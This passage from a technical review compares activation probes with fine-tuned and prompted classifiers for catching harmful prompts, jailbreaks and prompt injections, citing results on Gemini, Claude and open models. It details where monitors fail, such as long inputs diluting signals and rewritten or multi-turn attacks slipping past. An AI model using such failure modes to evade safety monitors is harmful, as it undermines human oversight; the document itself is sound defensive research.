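The developer can then add one kind of expressiveness at a time. In an invented example, these are the TPRs at 0.1% FPR for four probes that read the same layer:

| | Mean pooling | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|
| No MLP | 52% | 63% |
| With MLP | 55% | 64% |

Attention pooling adds 9 to 11 points and the MLP adds 1 to 3, so the developer should keep the pooling and probably drop the MLP. A developer who compared only the linear probe with the MLP-plus-attention probe would see a 12-point gain and might keep an MLP that contributes little. The same kind of table works for span, comparing one layer with several instead of comparing probes with and without an MLP.

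MLP and attention probes also need to be trained with several seeds, because their results depend on the random starting point. On the public tasks, the best of Kramár and colleagues' 100 seeds beat the median seed by about 0.011 AUROC, roughly a third of the attention probe's lead over logistic regression. Comparing the best seed of one design with a single run of another would exaggerate the difference. The developer should compare medians, or choose each design's seed on validation data and report its test score.

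The validation data should differ from the training data the way real traffic will. One method is to hold out whole sources. With 28 sources, as in FIBS, a developer could train on 22 and use the other six to choose the design, settings and seed. If there are few positives, the developer can rotate which ones to hold out and average the results.

The final test needs data that wasn't used to make any earlier choice, including how to word a question or which component to read. It also needs enough harmful texts to detect a real difference between probes. With 200 harmful texts, a measured TPR of 65% has a margin of error of about 6.6 points, so a lead of two or three points would be a weak reason to choose the more expressive probe.

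## What happens to richer probes when real inputs differ from the training data?

Both linear and richer probes can fail when real inputs differ from the training data, and extra expressiveness helps only when it suits the way the inputs have changed. The most detailed evidence comes from Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens. A probe that pooled within short windows missed 3% of the attacks placed in long inputs, while a mean-pooled linear probe missed 99%. Two other expressive probes in the same study caught every long attack but flagged 44% and 82% of the long harmless inputs.

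Studies on public datasets suggest a different cause of failure. Probes often learn the wording of a particular set of harmful prompts, and MLP probes do this about as readily as linear ones.

### How DeepMind tested its probes

The guarded model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts inputs of about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short prompts from ordinary traffic, and 41 multi-turn attacks, which begin harmlessly and become malicious over several messages. They also describe training on hard negatives, but their published counts include none.

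They then scored every probe on nine test sets. Two contained ordinary traffic: 33,132 short coding prompts, and 812 prompts that combined a coding question with whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Two contained hard negatives, which were harmless single prompts or conversations about security. The other five contained attacks: short prompts, requests placed among long stretches of code, multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks (prompts altered to get past safeguards), and attacks that a language model had rewritten.

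Some of these sets are small. The published percentages are consistent with set sizes of 231 long attacks and 61 multi-turn hard negatives, so one conversation would change the false alarm rate on the hard negatives by 1.6 percentage points.

The weights of 50, 5 and 2 that set the thresholds also combine the nine error rates into one score:

weighted error = [50 × (sum of 2 FPRs on ordinary traffic) + 2 × (sum of 2 FPRs on hard negatives) + 5 × (sum of 5 FNRs on attacks)] / 129

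Missing every long attack would add 3.9 points to a probe's weighted error, while flagging every long harmless prompt would add 38.8. This weighting reflects the rarity of real attacks, but it also means a probe can miss every long attack and still have a fairly low weighted error.

The validation data contained only short prompts. Each probe therefore met long inputs with a threshold that Kramár and colleagues had chosen without them.

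### Results on long inputs

The table gives the percentage of long attacks that each classifier missed, the percentage of long harmless prompts it flagged, and its weighted error (%) over all nine sets. The Gemini models are external classifiers that Kramár and colleagues prompted to judge the text.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
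| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 0.2 | 2.21 |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.38 |
| Rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.50 |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2.53 |
| Rolling attention (the selected probe) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4 | 0.2 | 3.71 |
| Linear, mean pooling | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
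| Linear, EMA pooling | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.63 |
| Attention, scored with MultiMax | 0.0 | 44.0 | 21.93 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.1 | 38.14 |

The mean-pooled linear probe and the plain attention probe failed because harmless tokens diluted the signal. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes flag too much on long inputs, but in their results the plain attention probe raised no false alarms on those inputs and missed 88% of the attacks. Flash Lite, the weakest prompted model, also did poorly on long inputs, missing more than half of the attacks.

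The rolling attention probe uses 10-token windows, unlike the plain one, and this change cut the misses from 88% to 3%. Both probes contain an MLP, so nonlinearity can't explain the improvement. The test also suits a windowed probe, because each malicious request sits in one place in the text.

The linear probe with EMA pooling applies a similar pooling rule to weaker token scores. It caught 98% of the long attacks with no more parameters than the mean-pooled probe, but it flagged 14% of the long harmless prompts. A maximum is more sensitive to errors in the token scores than a mean is.

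### More heads and harder maxima

The MultiMax probes failed in the opposite direction from the mean-pooled ones. Their scores on harmless text tend to rise with length, so a threshold set on short prompts is too low for long ones. This increase adds up across heads, so doubling the number of heads should roughly double it.

| Probe | Heads | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
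| Rolling attention | 10 | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Rolling attention | 20 | 1.0% | 2.74% |
| Rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 10 | 1.9% | 2.50% |
| Rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 20 | 6.5% | 4.50% |
| MultiMax | 10 | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax | 20 | 82.1% | 38.14% |

Extra heads made little difference when the probe averaged within windows, but they hurt more as the pooling moved closer to taking single-token maxima. The pooling used in training also mattered. A probe trained with plain attention flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts after switching to MultiMax, while one trained with rolling attention flagged 1.9% after the same switch. Rolling attention already takes a maximum during training, which probably pushes harmless tokens towards lower scores.

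Much of this damage comes from the thresholds. In an earlier version of the analysis, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, which led to higher thresholds. The attention probe scored with MultiMax then flagged 3.8% of the long harmless prompts instead of 44.0%, while its misses on long attacks rose only from 0% to 2.2%. So the probe scored most long attacks above most long harmless prompts, and its original threshold was too low. The 20-head MultiMax probe still flagged 23.4% at its higher threshold, so a poor threshold explains less of its failure.

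A developer could choose the threshold using some long prompts, or let it rise with length. Either would only require running the probe on long inputs, which takes much less compute than training on them. Kramár and colleagues kept the validation and test distributions apart to avoid tuning thresholds on the kind of data used to measure the final error. Their test is therefore stricter than what a careful developer would face, at least for shifts the developer can foresee.

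### Training on long inputs

The attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the long attacks and had the lowest weighted error of any probe, 2.38%. The plain attention design can therefore handle long texts, but it needs long training examples to learn weights large enough to overcome the dilution.

Including long prompts raised the cost of training 22-fold. At two bytes per number, activations the size of Llama-3.2-1B's take up about 3.7 gigabytes for one layer of a 900,000-token prompt, so a few hundred such prompts exceed a terabyte. Because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory, Kramár and colleagues had to write a pipeline that moved them in and out during training. The selected rolling attention probe, trained only on short prompts, came within 0.3 points of the result from training with long ones.

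AlphaEvolve's design also came close, at 2.53%. The probe was trained without long prompts, but the search that produced the design used errors on some long prompts as feedback. A change of pooling rule can replace expensive training data, but only when the developer knows which shift to expect and can choose the rule to suit it.

### Shifts other than length

Pooling over windows solved only part of the problem. The table shows error rates on the other six sets. It omits short ordinary traffic, where every classifier in the table flagged about 1% or less.

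| Test set | Linear, mean | Linear, EMA | Attention | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3 | 5.4 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 47.6 | 14.2 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 11.4 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
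| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 8.2 | 75.4 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.7 |

Expressive probes missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, compared with 70.5% for the mean-pooled linear probe, and also beat Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the selected probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, only slightly fewer than the mean-pooled linear probe. The linear probe with EMA pooling missed the fewest multi-turn and rewritten attacks of the five classifiers, but it also flagged 46 of the 61 harmless multi-turn conversations, so it was mostly detecting that a conversation was about security.

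No classifier in the study was best on every set. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data. The 41 multi-turn attacks they trained on were probably too few for a probe to learn how such conversations develop.

### Architecture, seeds and uncertainty

Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the weighted test error by a median of 0.3 points across designs and an average of 0.8 points. Changing the architecture from the mean-pooled linear probe (6.4% error) to the best design (2.5%) lowered it by 3.9 points, about 13 times the median gain from seed selection and about five times the average gain.

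The two numbers differ because the choice of seed has a large effect on a few designs but little effect on most. For the 20-head rolling attention probe scored with MultiMax, the median seed had an error of 7.6%, the selected seed 4.5% and the best seed on the test data 2.2%. For the selected probe, the same figures were 2.7%, 2.6% and 2.2%. A design this sensitive to the seed is risky to deploy, since you can't tell from short validation prompts which seed will work well on long ones.

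Kramár and colleagues may also have undertrained their linear baseline, which would make architecture look more important than it is, as happened on the public classification tasks. Their type of optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 could move a weight only about 0.1 in total. Better tuning might have improved the linear probe on short attacks and jailbreaks, but it would not have stopped 900,000 tokens from diluting a short request.

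The results are too uncertain to rank the best probes clearly. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their seeds, the probe they selected beat the plain attention probe in more than 99.6% of cases and the linear probes in all of them. It beat AlphaEvolve's final design in only 51% of cases and the version scored with MultiMax in 48%. They chose it over the MultiMax version because its error bars were much narrower, although its error was slightly higher.

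The paper's claim that the rolling attention probe with MultiMax scoring "outperforms all LLMs" is inconsistent with its reported errors. The probe's error of 2.50% is lower than Flash Lite's but higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.04% and Pro's 2.21%. The claim may be left over from the earlier weighting, under which two of the rolling attention probes had errors of 0.87% and 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash.

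Applying the stated weights to the nine published error rates doesn't exactly reproduce the printed scores. It gives about 3.1% for Flash, 3.6% for the rolling attention probe with MultiMax scoring and 4.1% for Pro, which keeps Flash first but puts Pro behind the probe. The error bars also aren't directly comparable, because those for probes show how much the result would change with another 100 seeds, while those for prompted models show how much it would change with another test set. The best probes and the two stronger Gemini models therefore seem to perform about equally well on this test.

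### When probes learn the wording of a dataset

Length is an obvious difference between training and use. Differences in wording are easier to overlook.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful prompts from one other collection. The probes were support vector machines, which fit a boundary between two classes, and they used the last token's activation at the last layer. On new prompts from the same collections, accuracy was at least 98.8% for all seven language models tested. On HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests that the probes had not seen, accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%.

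Sentence type may explain much of this collapse. One of the harmful training collections, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, whereas Alpaca contains instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe can separate the two by classifying questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. Such a probe would miss AdvBench's harmful requests, which are mostly phrased as instructions.

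To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless and keep the grammar. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts correctly, flagging the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewritten prompts to change their sentence patterns, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

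These experiments show that the probes depended on phrasing, but the activations may still contain a usable signal of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked the same language models whether a request was safe, the models classified between 96.5% and 100% of the prompts correctly. This fits Tillman and Mossing's finding that asking the language model a question made probes more reliable on unfamiliar texts.

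Part of the collapse may come from a misplaced threshold, which is less worrying than a failure to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. Every unseen collection contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so accuracy depended entirely on a threshold fitted to different data. As in Shire and Kim's tests, a shift in all the scores could have made the threshold wrong without changing the ranking. Wang and colleagues report no AUROC on the unseen collections, so their results can't distinguish the two kinds of failure.

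### Why it matters what a detector relies on

A developer cares about a detector's errors in real traffic but can measure only its errors on a test set. Knowing what the detector relies on helps predict how the two will differ.

Suppose a probe reacts to the word "exploit", which appears in 90% of the harmful test prompts and 1% of the harmless ones. Its measured TPR is 90% and its FPR is 1%. If 30% of harmless prompts in a service for security engineers contained the word, the FPR there would be 30%, and a million exchanges would produce about 300,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. A test set without prompts from security engineers would not reveal this problem, but a developer who knew that the probe reacts to the word could predict it.

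To find out where a detector will fail, a developer therefore has to do some of the same work as researchers who study language models. The developer shares part of their concern about expressive probes, but doesn't have to address it by making the probe simple, as long as the cues the probe uses also hold in real traffic.

An easy first check is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only words. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, a simple statistical method based on word counts, which was 84% to 100% accurate on the collections that the probes had trained on. As with a control task in explanatory work, if word counts do as well as the probe, a high score on that test is no evidence that the probe uses anything deeper. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the probe relies on words either, since two classifiers can reach it in different ways, so the rewritten prompts are stronger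 evidence.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, made the same comparison on harder prompts from XSTest, which pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that contain the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" On types of prompt left out of training, linear probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. The probes therefore used information beyond the vocabulary, which qualifies the conclusion of Wang and colleagues.

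On 2,474 prompts from other sources, however, the probes' lead was between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the language model. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in this set that sound harmful. Training on hard negatives had made the probes less sensitive to some alarming words but had not enabled them to detect harm in general. Tsatsos used only 450 training prompts, and a larger, more varied set of hard negatives might work better.

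### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the effect on a much larger benchmark of about 105,000 texts from 18 public datasets. The texts cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless prompts and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material such as emails that an AI agent processes). In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset contributes to both the training and test data. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained the probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

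| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation made all four of these linear probes look almost perfect and hid the difference between the Gemma and Qwen models. Of the 17 datasets left after Fomin merged two similar ones, six contain only malicious texts and five only harmless ones, so recognising a text's source is often enough to classify it. Fomin trained a classifier to name the source from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and it was right 89% of the time.

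The benchmark also gives an idea of how much varied training data helps. Wang et al. and Fomin both used the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows their accuracy, in percent, on the same three unseen datasets.

| Training data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
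| All Fomin's datasets except the one tested | 99.6 | 42.8 | 90.8 |

The probe with the broadest training data did best on all three. The comparison is rough, because Fomin had about 100 times as many examples and HarmBench stayed in the training data for the AdvBench test, but the difference is larger than any Wang and colleagues found between classifiers.

Fomin also measured how far individual cues depend on a single dataset. The method uses a linear probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder and compares each feature's weight with and without every dataset:

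*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ)

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* when the probe trains on all the datasets, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset *i* is left out. A value near 1 means the feature matters whichever dataset is left out. One feature that was much more common in malicious texts had a value of 0.03, so nearly all its weight came from one dataset. With a cutoff of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most important features on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) depended on particular datasets, though the share ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cutoff.

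Removing those 14 features barely changed the results, because other features carried the same information. Six other methods, including reweighting the examples and deleting the directions that identify a dataset, did not close the gap either. Deleting those directions raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset but lowered it by 34 on another. The activations that distinguish datasets partly overlap with those that distinguish harmful from harmless texts, so a developer can't easily remove one kind of information and keep the other.

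### Do richer probes suffer more than linear ones?

Wang and colleagues found no sign on Gemma-3-4B that an MLP probe loses more accuracy than a linear one when the dataset changes. A larger loss would be expected if the MLP learned more of the accidental differences in the training data. Two linear classifiers and an MLP with 100 hidden units all reached 99.0% on familiar data and between 23% and 30% on the harmless rewritten prompts. On the paraphrased versions, the MLP reached 90.2% and the linear support vector machine 82.7%. This suggests that the problem is mainly the training data, which all three classifiers shared.

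Fomin compared a linear probe with an MLP of 512 hidden units on Llama-3.1-8B, using leave-one-dataset-out testing. The linear probe had a higher AUROC, 0.912 against 0.841, but the accuracies were much closer, at 81.8% for the linear probe and 80.1% for the MLP. The MLP was more accurate on 11 of the 17 datasets, tied on two and less accurate on four.

The linear probe's lead in accuracy comes from a single dataset, LLMail, which contains 9,998 emails with hidden instructions. The linear probe caught 71.4% of them, compared with 45.8% for the MLP. Without LLMail, the MLP would lead by 83.7% to 82.9%. The training data for that test included 10,000 harmless emails from the company Enron, so the MLP may have learned more thoroughly than the linear probe that text formatted as an email is safe.

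The AUROC figures are harder to interpret because many datasets contain only one class, so Fomin had to pool the scores of 17 separately trained probes into one ranking. If the MLP's scores vary more in scale between training runs, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its own texts well. Confident mistakes would also lower it, and the published results don't separate the two causes.

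Neither study shows that an MLP probe generalises worse on average, but its failures in Fomin's test were more concentrated. The same was true of the 20-head MultiMax probe in the Gemini study, which did well on short prompts but flagged 82% of the long harmless ones. An average over test sets can hide such a failure. In Fomin's benchmark, the two probes differed by 1.7 points in average accuracy but by 25.6 points on hostile emails.

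## How do probes compare with fine-tuned and prompted classifiers?

A probe on a large language model detects harmful content about as well as a separate, much smaller language model. In two studies that trained probes and fine-tuned classifiers on the same examples, the best probes matched classifiers whose size or computation was roughly 2% to 17% of the large model's. Retraining even one layer of the large model gave better detection than a probe. Probes and text classifiers also tend to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores can work better than using either alone.

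A developer can fine-tune an external classifier by adjusting its weights on labelled examples, or just prompt it to judge the text. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes only with prompted Gemini models, and the best probes performed about as well as the two stronger models. A fine-tuned classifier is usually harder for a probe to match, because it learns from the same examples as the probe.

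### Anthropic's comparison with fine-tuned models

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes on a large Claude model and compared them with smaller Claude models that they fine-tuned as classifiers. Claude 3.5 models wrote the training set of about 70,000 prompts. Half were attempts to obtain information about biological weapons and half were harmless, and the researchers translated or disguised many of them.

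About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions, some disguised in ways that did not occur in training. The other 2,500 were prompts from red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) that had led a model to give a harmful answer. The harmless test prompts included many that sound harmful, so false positive rates were higher than they would be on ordinary traffic.

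The table ranks the detectors by log-space AUROC, from weakest to strongest. Some neighbouring entries are practically tied, such as the EMA and suffix probes, or model L and the retrained final layer.

| Detector | Assumed cost (% of the guarded model) |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuned model XS | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned model S | 2 |
| Linear probe, EMA pooling | 0.1 |
| Suffix probe | 3 |
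| Fine-tuned model M | 9 |
| Fine-tuned model L | 25 |
| Guarded model, final layer retrained | 4.25 |
| Guarded model, all layers retrained | 100 |

Switching the same trained probe from mean to EMA pooling raised its performance from below that of a model with 0.6% compute overhead to above that of one with 2% overhead. The suffix probe did no better than the EMA probe, although it makes the guarded model process an extra question.

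Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models confidential, so the compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative. They affect the exact savings but not the ranking. The comparison may also favor the probes, because the researchers trained each small model on an amount of data proportional to its size. They note that a developer who wanted the best low-compute classifier would train it on much more.

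### Retraining the final layers

Retraining the final layer gives a detector far more capacity than a probe while still reusing most of the guarded model's computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained a separate version of the last layer to complete a question about the prompt with "harmful" or "not". This classifier shares the earlier layers with the guarded model, which still uses its original last layer to write answers. In a model the size of Llama-3.2-1B, one layer has roughly 60 million parameters, compared with 2,049 for a linear probe.

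The suffix probe also uses the activation that follows a question about harm, so the two methods differ mainly in the trained layer. That layer raised detection from below that of the model costing 9% to about that of the model costing 25%. It can combine features nonlinearly and draw on earlier tokens, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain. All these versions performed slightly worse than the fully retrained model, and the differences between them were no larger than those between training runs. The best learning rate depended strongly on the number of retrained layers, so imperfect tuning could have hidden a small improvement.

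Validation loss would have misled a developer choosing between these models. Partly retrained models had a much higher validation loss, measured on prompts like those in training, than fully trained models with the same test performance. Their loss was close to that of much smaller models that did far worse on the test. The researchers suggest that a larger starting model generalises better to unfamiliar prompts, which a loss measured on familiar prompts can't show.

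### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues found a similar relation between probes and smaller models on a different task, using open models whose sizes are public. Their probes detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in four languages. It also labelled the test texts, which came from six other datasets, including medical notes and red-teaming records. The probes may therefore have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, although human annotators agreed with most of the labels they checked.

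The probes used layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best and differed little. The attention probe scored highest on the development data, and the softmax probe was slightly ahead on the test data. Probes that used only the last token did poorly, and those that took a maximum were generally weaker too. The researchers think this is because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens. In Anthropic's test, by contrast, a few harmful words could be hidden in a long prompt, and mean pooling did worst.

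The probes were compared with four models fine-tuned on the probes' synthetic training examples and with six prompted models. The prompted models classified conversations by which of two prewritten answers, one calling the conversation high-stakes and one low-stakes, they gave the higher probability. On average AUROC, the probes beat all the 1-billion-parameter models and the fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, but the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the largest prompted models did better. So the probes performed like a classifier with about 8 to 12 billion parameters, 11% to 17% of the size of the model they monitored.

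The paper also reports average AUROC for probes on three language models and for the same models when prompted to judge the text. It gives two different values for each of two prompted models and doesn't explain the difference.

| Language model | Attention probe | Prompted model, first value | Prompted model, second value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.877 | 0.916 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.913 | not given | 0.945 |
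| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.970 |

With the first values, the probe on the 8B model outperforms the same model when prompted, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that probes may be especially useful on smaller models. With the second values, prompting outperforms the probe on all three models, which does not support the suggestion. The gap between the two methods on the 70B model also grows from 0.013 to 0.054.

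At a 1% false positive rate (FPR), the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Even the prompted Llama-3.1-8B caught more than the probes. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the other classifiers should be used alone when a false alarm directly affects a user. At an FPR of 20% to 40%, the probes caught many more conversations than at 1%, which could be enough for a first filter.

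Fine-tuned classifiers can be as sensitive to training settings as probes. When the researchers changed the number of examples per update for Gemma-3-12B, its AUROC on one development dataset rose from below 0.7 to about 0.9. They suspect that limited tuning explains why this model did worse than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on some test sets. A probe outperforming Gemma-3-12B is therefore weak evidence that probes match fine-tuned models with 12 billion parameters.

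A prompted model can also write out its reasoning before it answers. This raised the AUROC of Gemma-3-12B from 0.908 to 0.959, but lowered that of Llama-3.3-70B from 0.970 to 0.928. The 1-billion-parameter Llama gave an unusable answer 77% of the time. Writing out reasoning also takes too long for most real-time monitoring.

### What a few examples from deployment add

A small number of real examples can make up for much of the difference between synthetic training data and real conversations. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the GPT-4o examples, then continued training them on examples from the development part of each test dataset. Adding 32 of these, half of them high-stakes, improved AUROC, and with more the probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Even with 256 real examples, a probe trained on both synthetic and real examples beat one trained only on real ones.

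The comparison is uneven because the researchers did not continue training the fine-tuned language models on the same examples. They also had no development data for two of the six datasets. On one of those, a set of mental health texts, the probes did worse than nearly all the language models, and the researchers don't know why.

The mean-pooled probe did best of the probes with small training sets, and the attention and softmax probes needed more examples to overtake it. From the same number of examples, the probes learned about as much as a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and more than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning a larger model may therefore be worthwhile only when there are enough labelled examples.

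### An all-layer probe on Claude Sonnet 4

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 with two fine-tuned external classifiers. The small one, S, came from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small one, XS, from an internal model about a third of that size. (These are different models from the S and XS of the earlier study.)

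They then ran the classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to obtain information about weapons of mass destruction. They excluded every red-teamer whose exchanges they had used for training. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer contained enough harmful detail and the classifier never flagged the exchange.

With every threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against the XS classifier and almost as few as against Haiku 4.5. The researchers acknowledge that they may understate this rate, because they count an attack as blocked even if the flag comes late in the answer.

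The probe worked best when it used both smoothing of scores over 16 tokens and softmax weights in the loss. It let the most attacks through with neither, and either one alone helped. Much shorter and much longer smoothing windows did worse than 16 tokens. Two other loss functions, based on the highest score so far in the exchange, did worse than the softmax-weighted loss.

Probes on fewer layers consistently missed more attacks than the probe on all layers. Extra layers make a linear probe more expressive. The changes to smoothing and loss also lowered the attack success rate, but without making the probe more expressive. A developer comparing a linear probe with an external classifier should therefore train the linear probe well before concluding that a more complex probe is needed.

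The probe reached this result with about a quarter of the available training exchanges, and training on more did not improve it. But the FIBS probes were still improving at 150,000 examples. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its training set, so the two results may not conflict.

The 7,000 exchanges were a fixed set, so no attacker could react to the probe's decisions. Anthropic's 2025 test had the same limitation, because its red-teamers had been attacking other classifiers. An attacker who targets the probe might find weaknesses that neither test contains, which could change how probes rank against external classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, red-teamers attacked a system that combined a probe with an external classifier, but not the probe alone.

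### False alarms on harmless science

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. They don't give the rates, so we can't tell how much of the probe's performance against attacks depended on these extra false alarms. The equal refusal rates on WildChat don't answer this, because general chat is a poor guide to false alarms on scientific requests.

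A possible cause is that the probe partly detects the topic. *The Entanglement Wall* tested this with 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic and in a similar form. Probes trained on general harmful and harmless requests flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in these pairs, but also 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Their AUROC was above 0.99 on general requests but 0.70 to 0.86 on the pairs.

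More expressive probes did not solve the problem. The study also trained logistic regression, a nonlinear support vector machine and an MLP on the same activations. They raised fewer false alarms but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. Probes trained on matched pairs could make the distinction in all three language models where the study tried this, so the activations contained the necessary information, but the probes had not learned to use it from the general training data.

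Classifiers that counted words also got worse on the pairs. The study had no fine-tuned external classifier, so it doesn't show whether one trained on the same general requests would be better at making the distinction. Anthropic's observation suggests it might, at least when the training data include harmless scientific requests.

### Why averaging a probe and a text classifier works

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers by taking a weighted average of their raw scores. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together let far fewer attacks through than either alone. Combining the two external classifiers gave only a modest gain, even though that pair costs more to run.

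An invented example shows why the two pairs can differ so much. Suppose two classifiers have scores with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 on harmless texts and 4 on harmful ones. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the variance of the average score is

(1 + *ρ*)/2

When the errors are identical, *ρ* is 1 and averaging changes nothing. When they are less correlated, averaging partly cancels each classifier's mistakes, so the scores of harmless and harmful texts overlap less. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the share of harmful texts caught at 0.1% FPR is as follows.

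| Detector | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|
| Either classifier alone | 82% |
| Average, error correlation 0.9 | 84% |
| Average, error correlation 0.4 | 95% |

Averaging helps less when one classifier is much weaker. If the second classifier had a mean score of 2 on harmful texts instead of 4, an equal-weight average would beat the stronger classifier only if the correlation were below about 0.13. McKenzie and colleagues saw this when they averaged their probe with a prompted Gemma-3-1B, and the average did much worse than the probe alone. Averaging the probe with a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B helped, even though that model was weaker than the probe.

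Cunningham, Wei and colleagues checked whether the classifiers made different errors by measuring how similarly pairs of them ranked the red-teaming exchanges. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier agreed with each other less than the two external classifiers did. Lower agreement could also mean that one classifier is noisier, so the gain from averaging is better evidence that their errors differ. The researchers chose the averaging weights on the test set, which slightly exaggerates the gain, but equal weights were already close to the best.

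There is good reason to expect the probe and an external classifier to make different errors. The external classifiers are separate models that Anthropic trained in the same way on the same kind of data, so they may make the same errors as each other. The probe instead uses activations that the guarded model computed to answer the user. It is also linear, so it can't learn some patterns that a fine-tuned model can.

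A text classifier can also lose information before it produces its answer. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) tested this with pairs of recorded agent runs. The messages and final action were identical within each pair, but one run left out part of the description of the tool the agent used, which made the action unsafe. The outputs of three fine-tuned safety classifiers ranked the unsafe run above the safe one no more often than chance. A direction fitted to the same classifiers' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

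The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the last layer, where a text classifier produces its answer. The ranking fell to near chance when the researchers edited the description of a tool the agent never used, so the direction was not just detecting edited descriptions. A probe on the middle layers can therefore catch some cases that a text classifier misses, even when the classifier's own activations contain the signal.

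### Comparisons with open guard models in 2026

A guard model is an external classifier fine-tuned for safety and released publicly, such as Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard. Several 2026 papers report that probes beat guard models, but in most of them only the probe was trained on examples from the same sources as the test set.

Many of these papers use the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with TPR:

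F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

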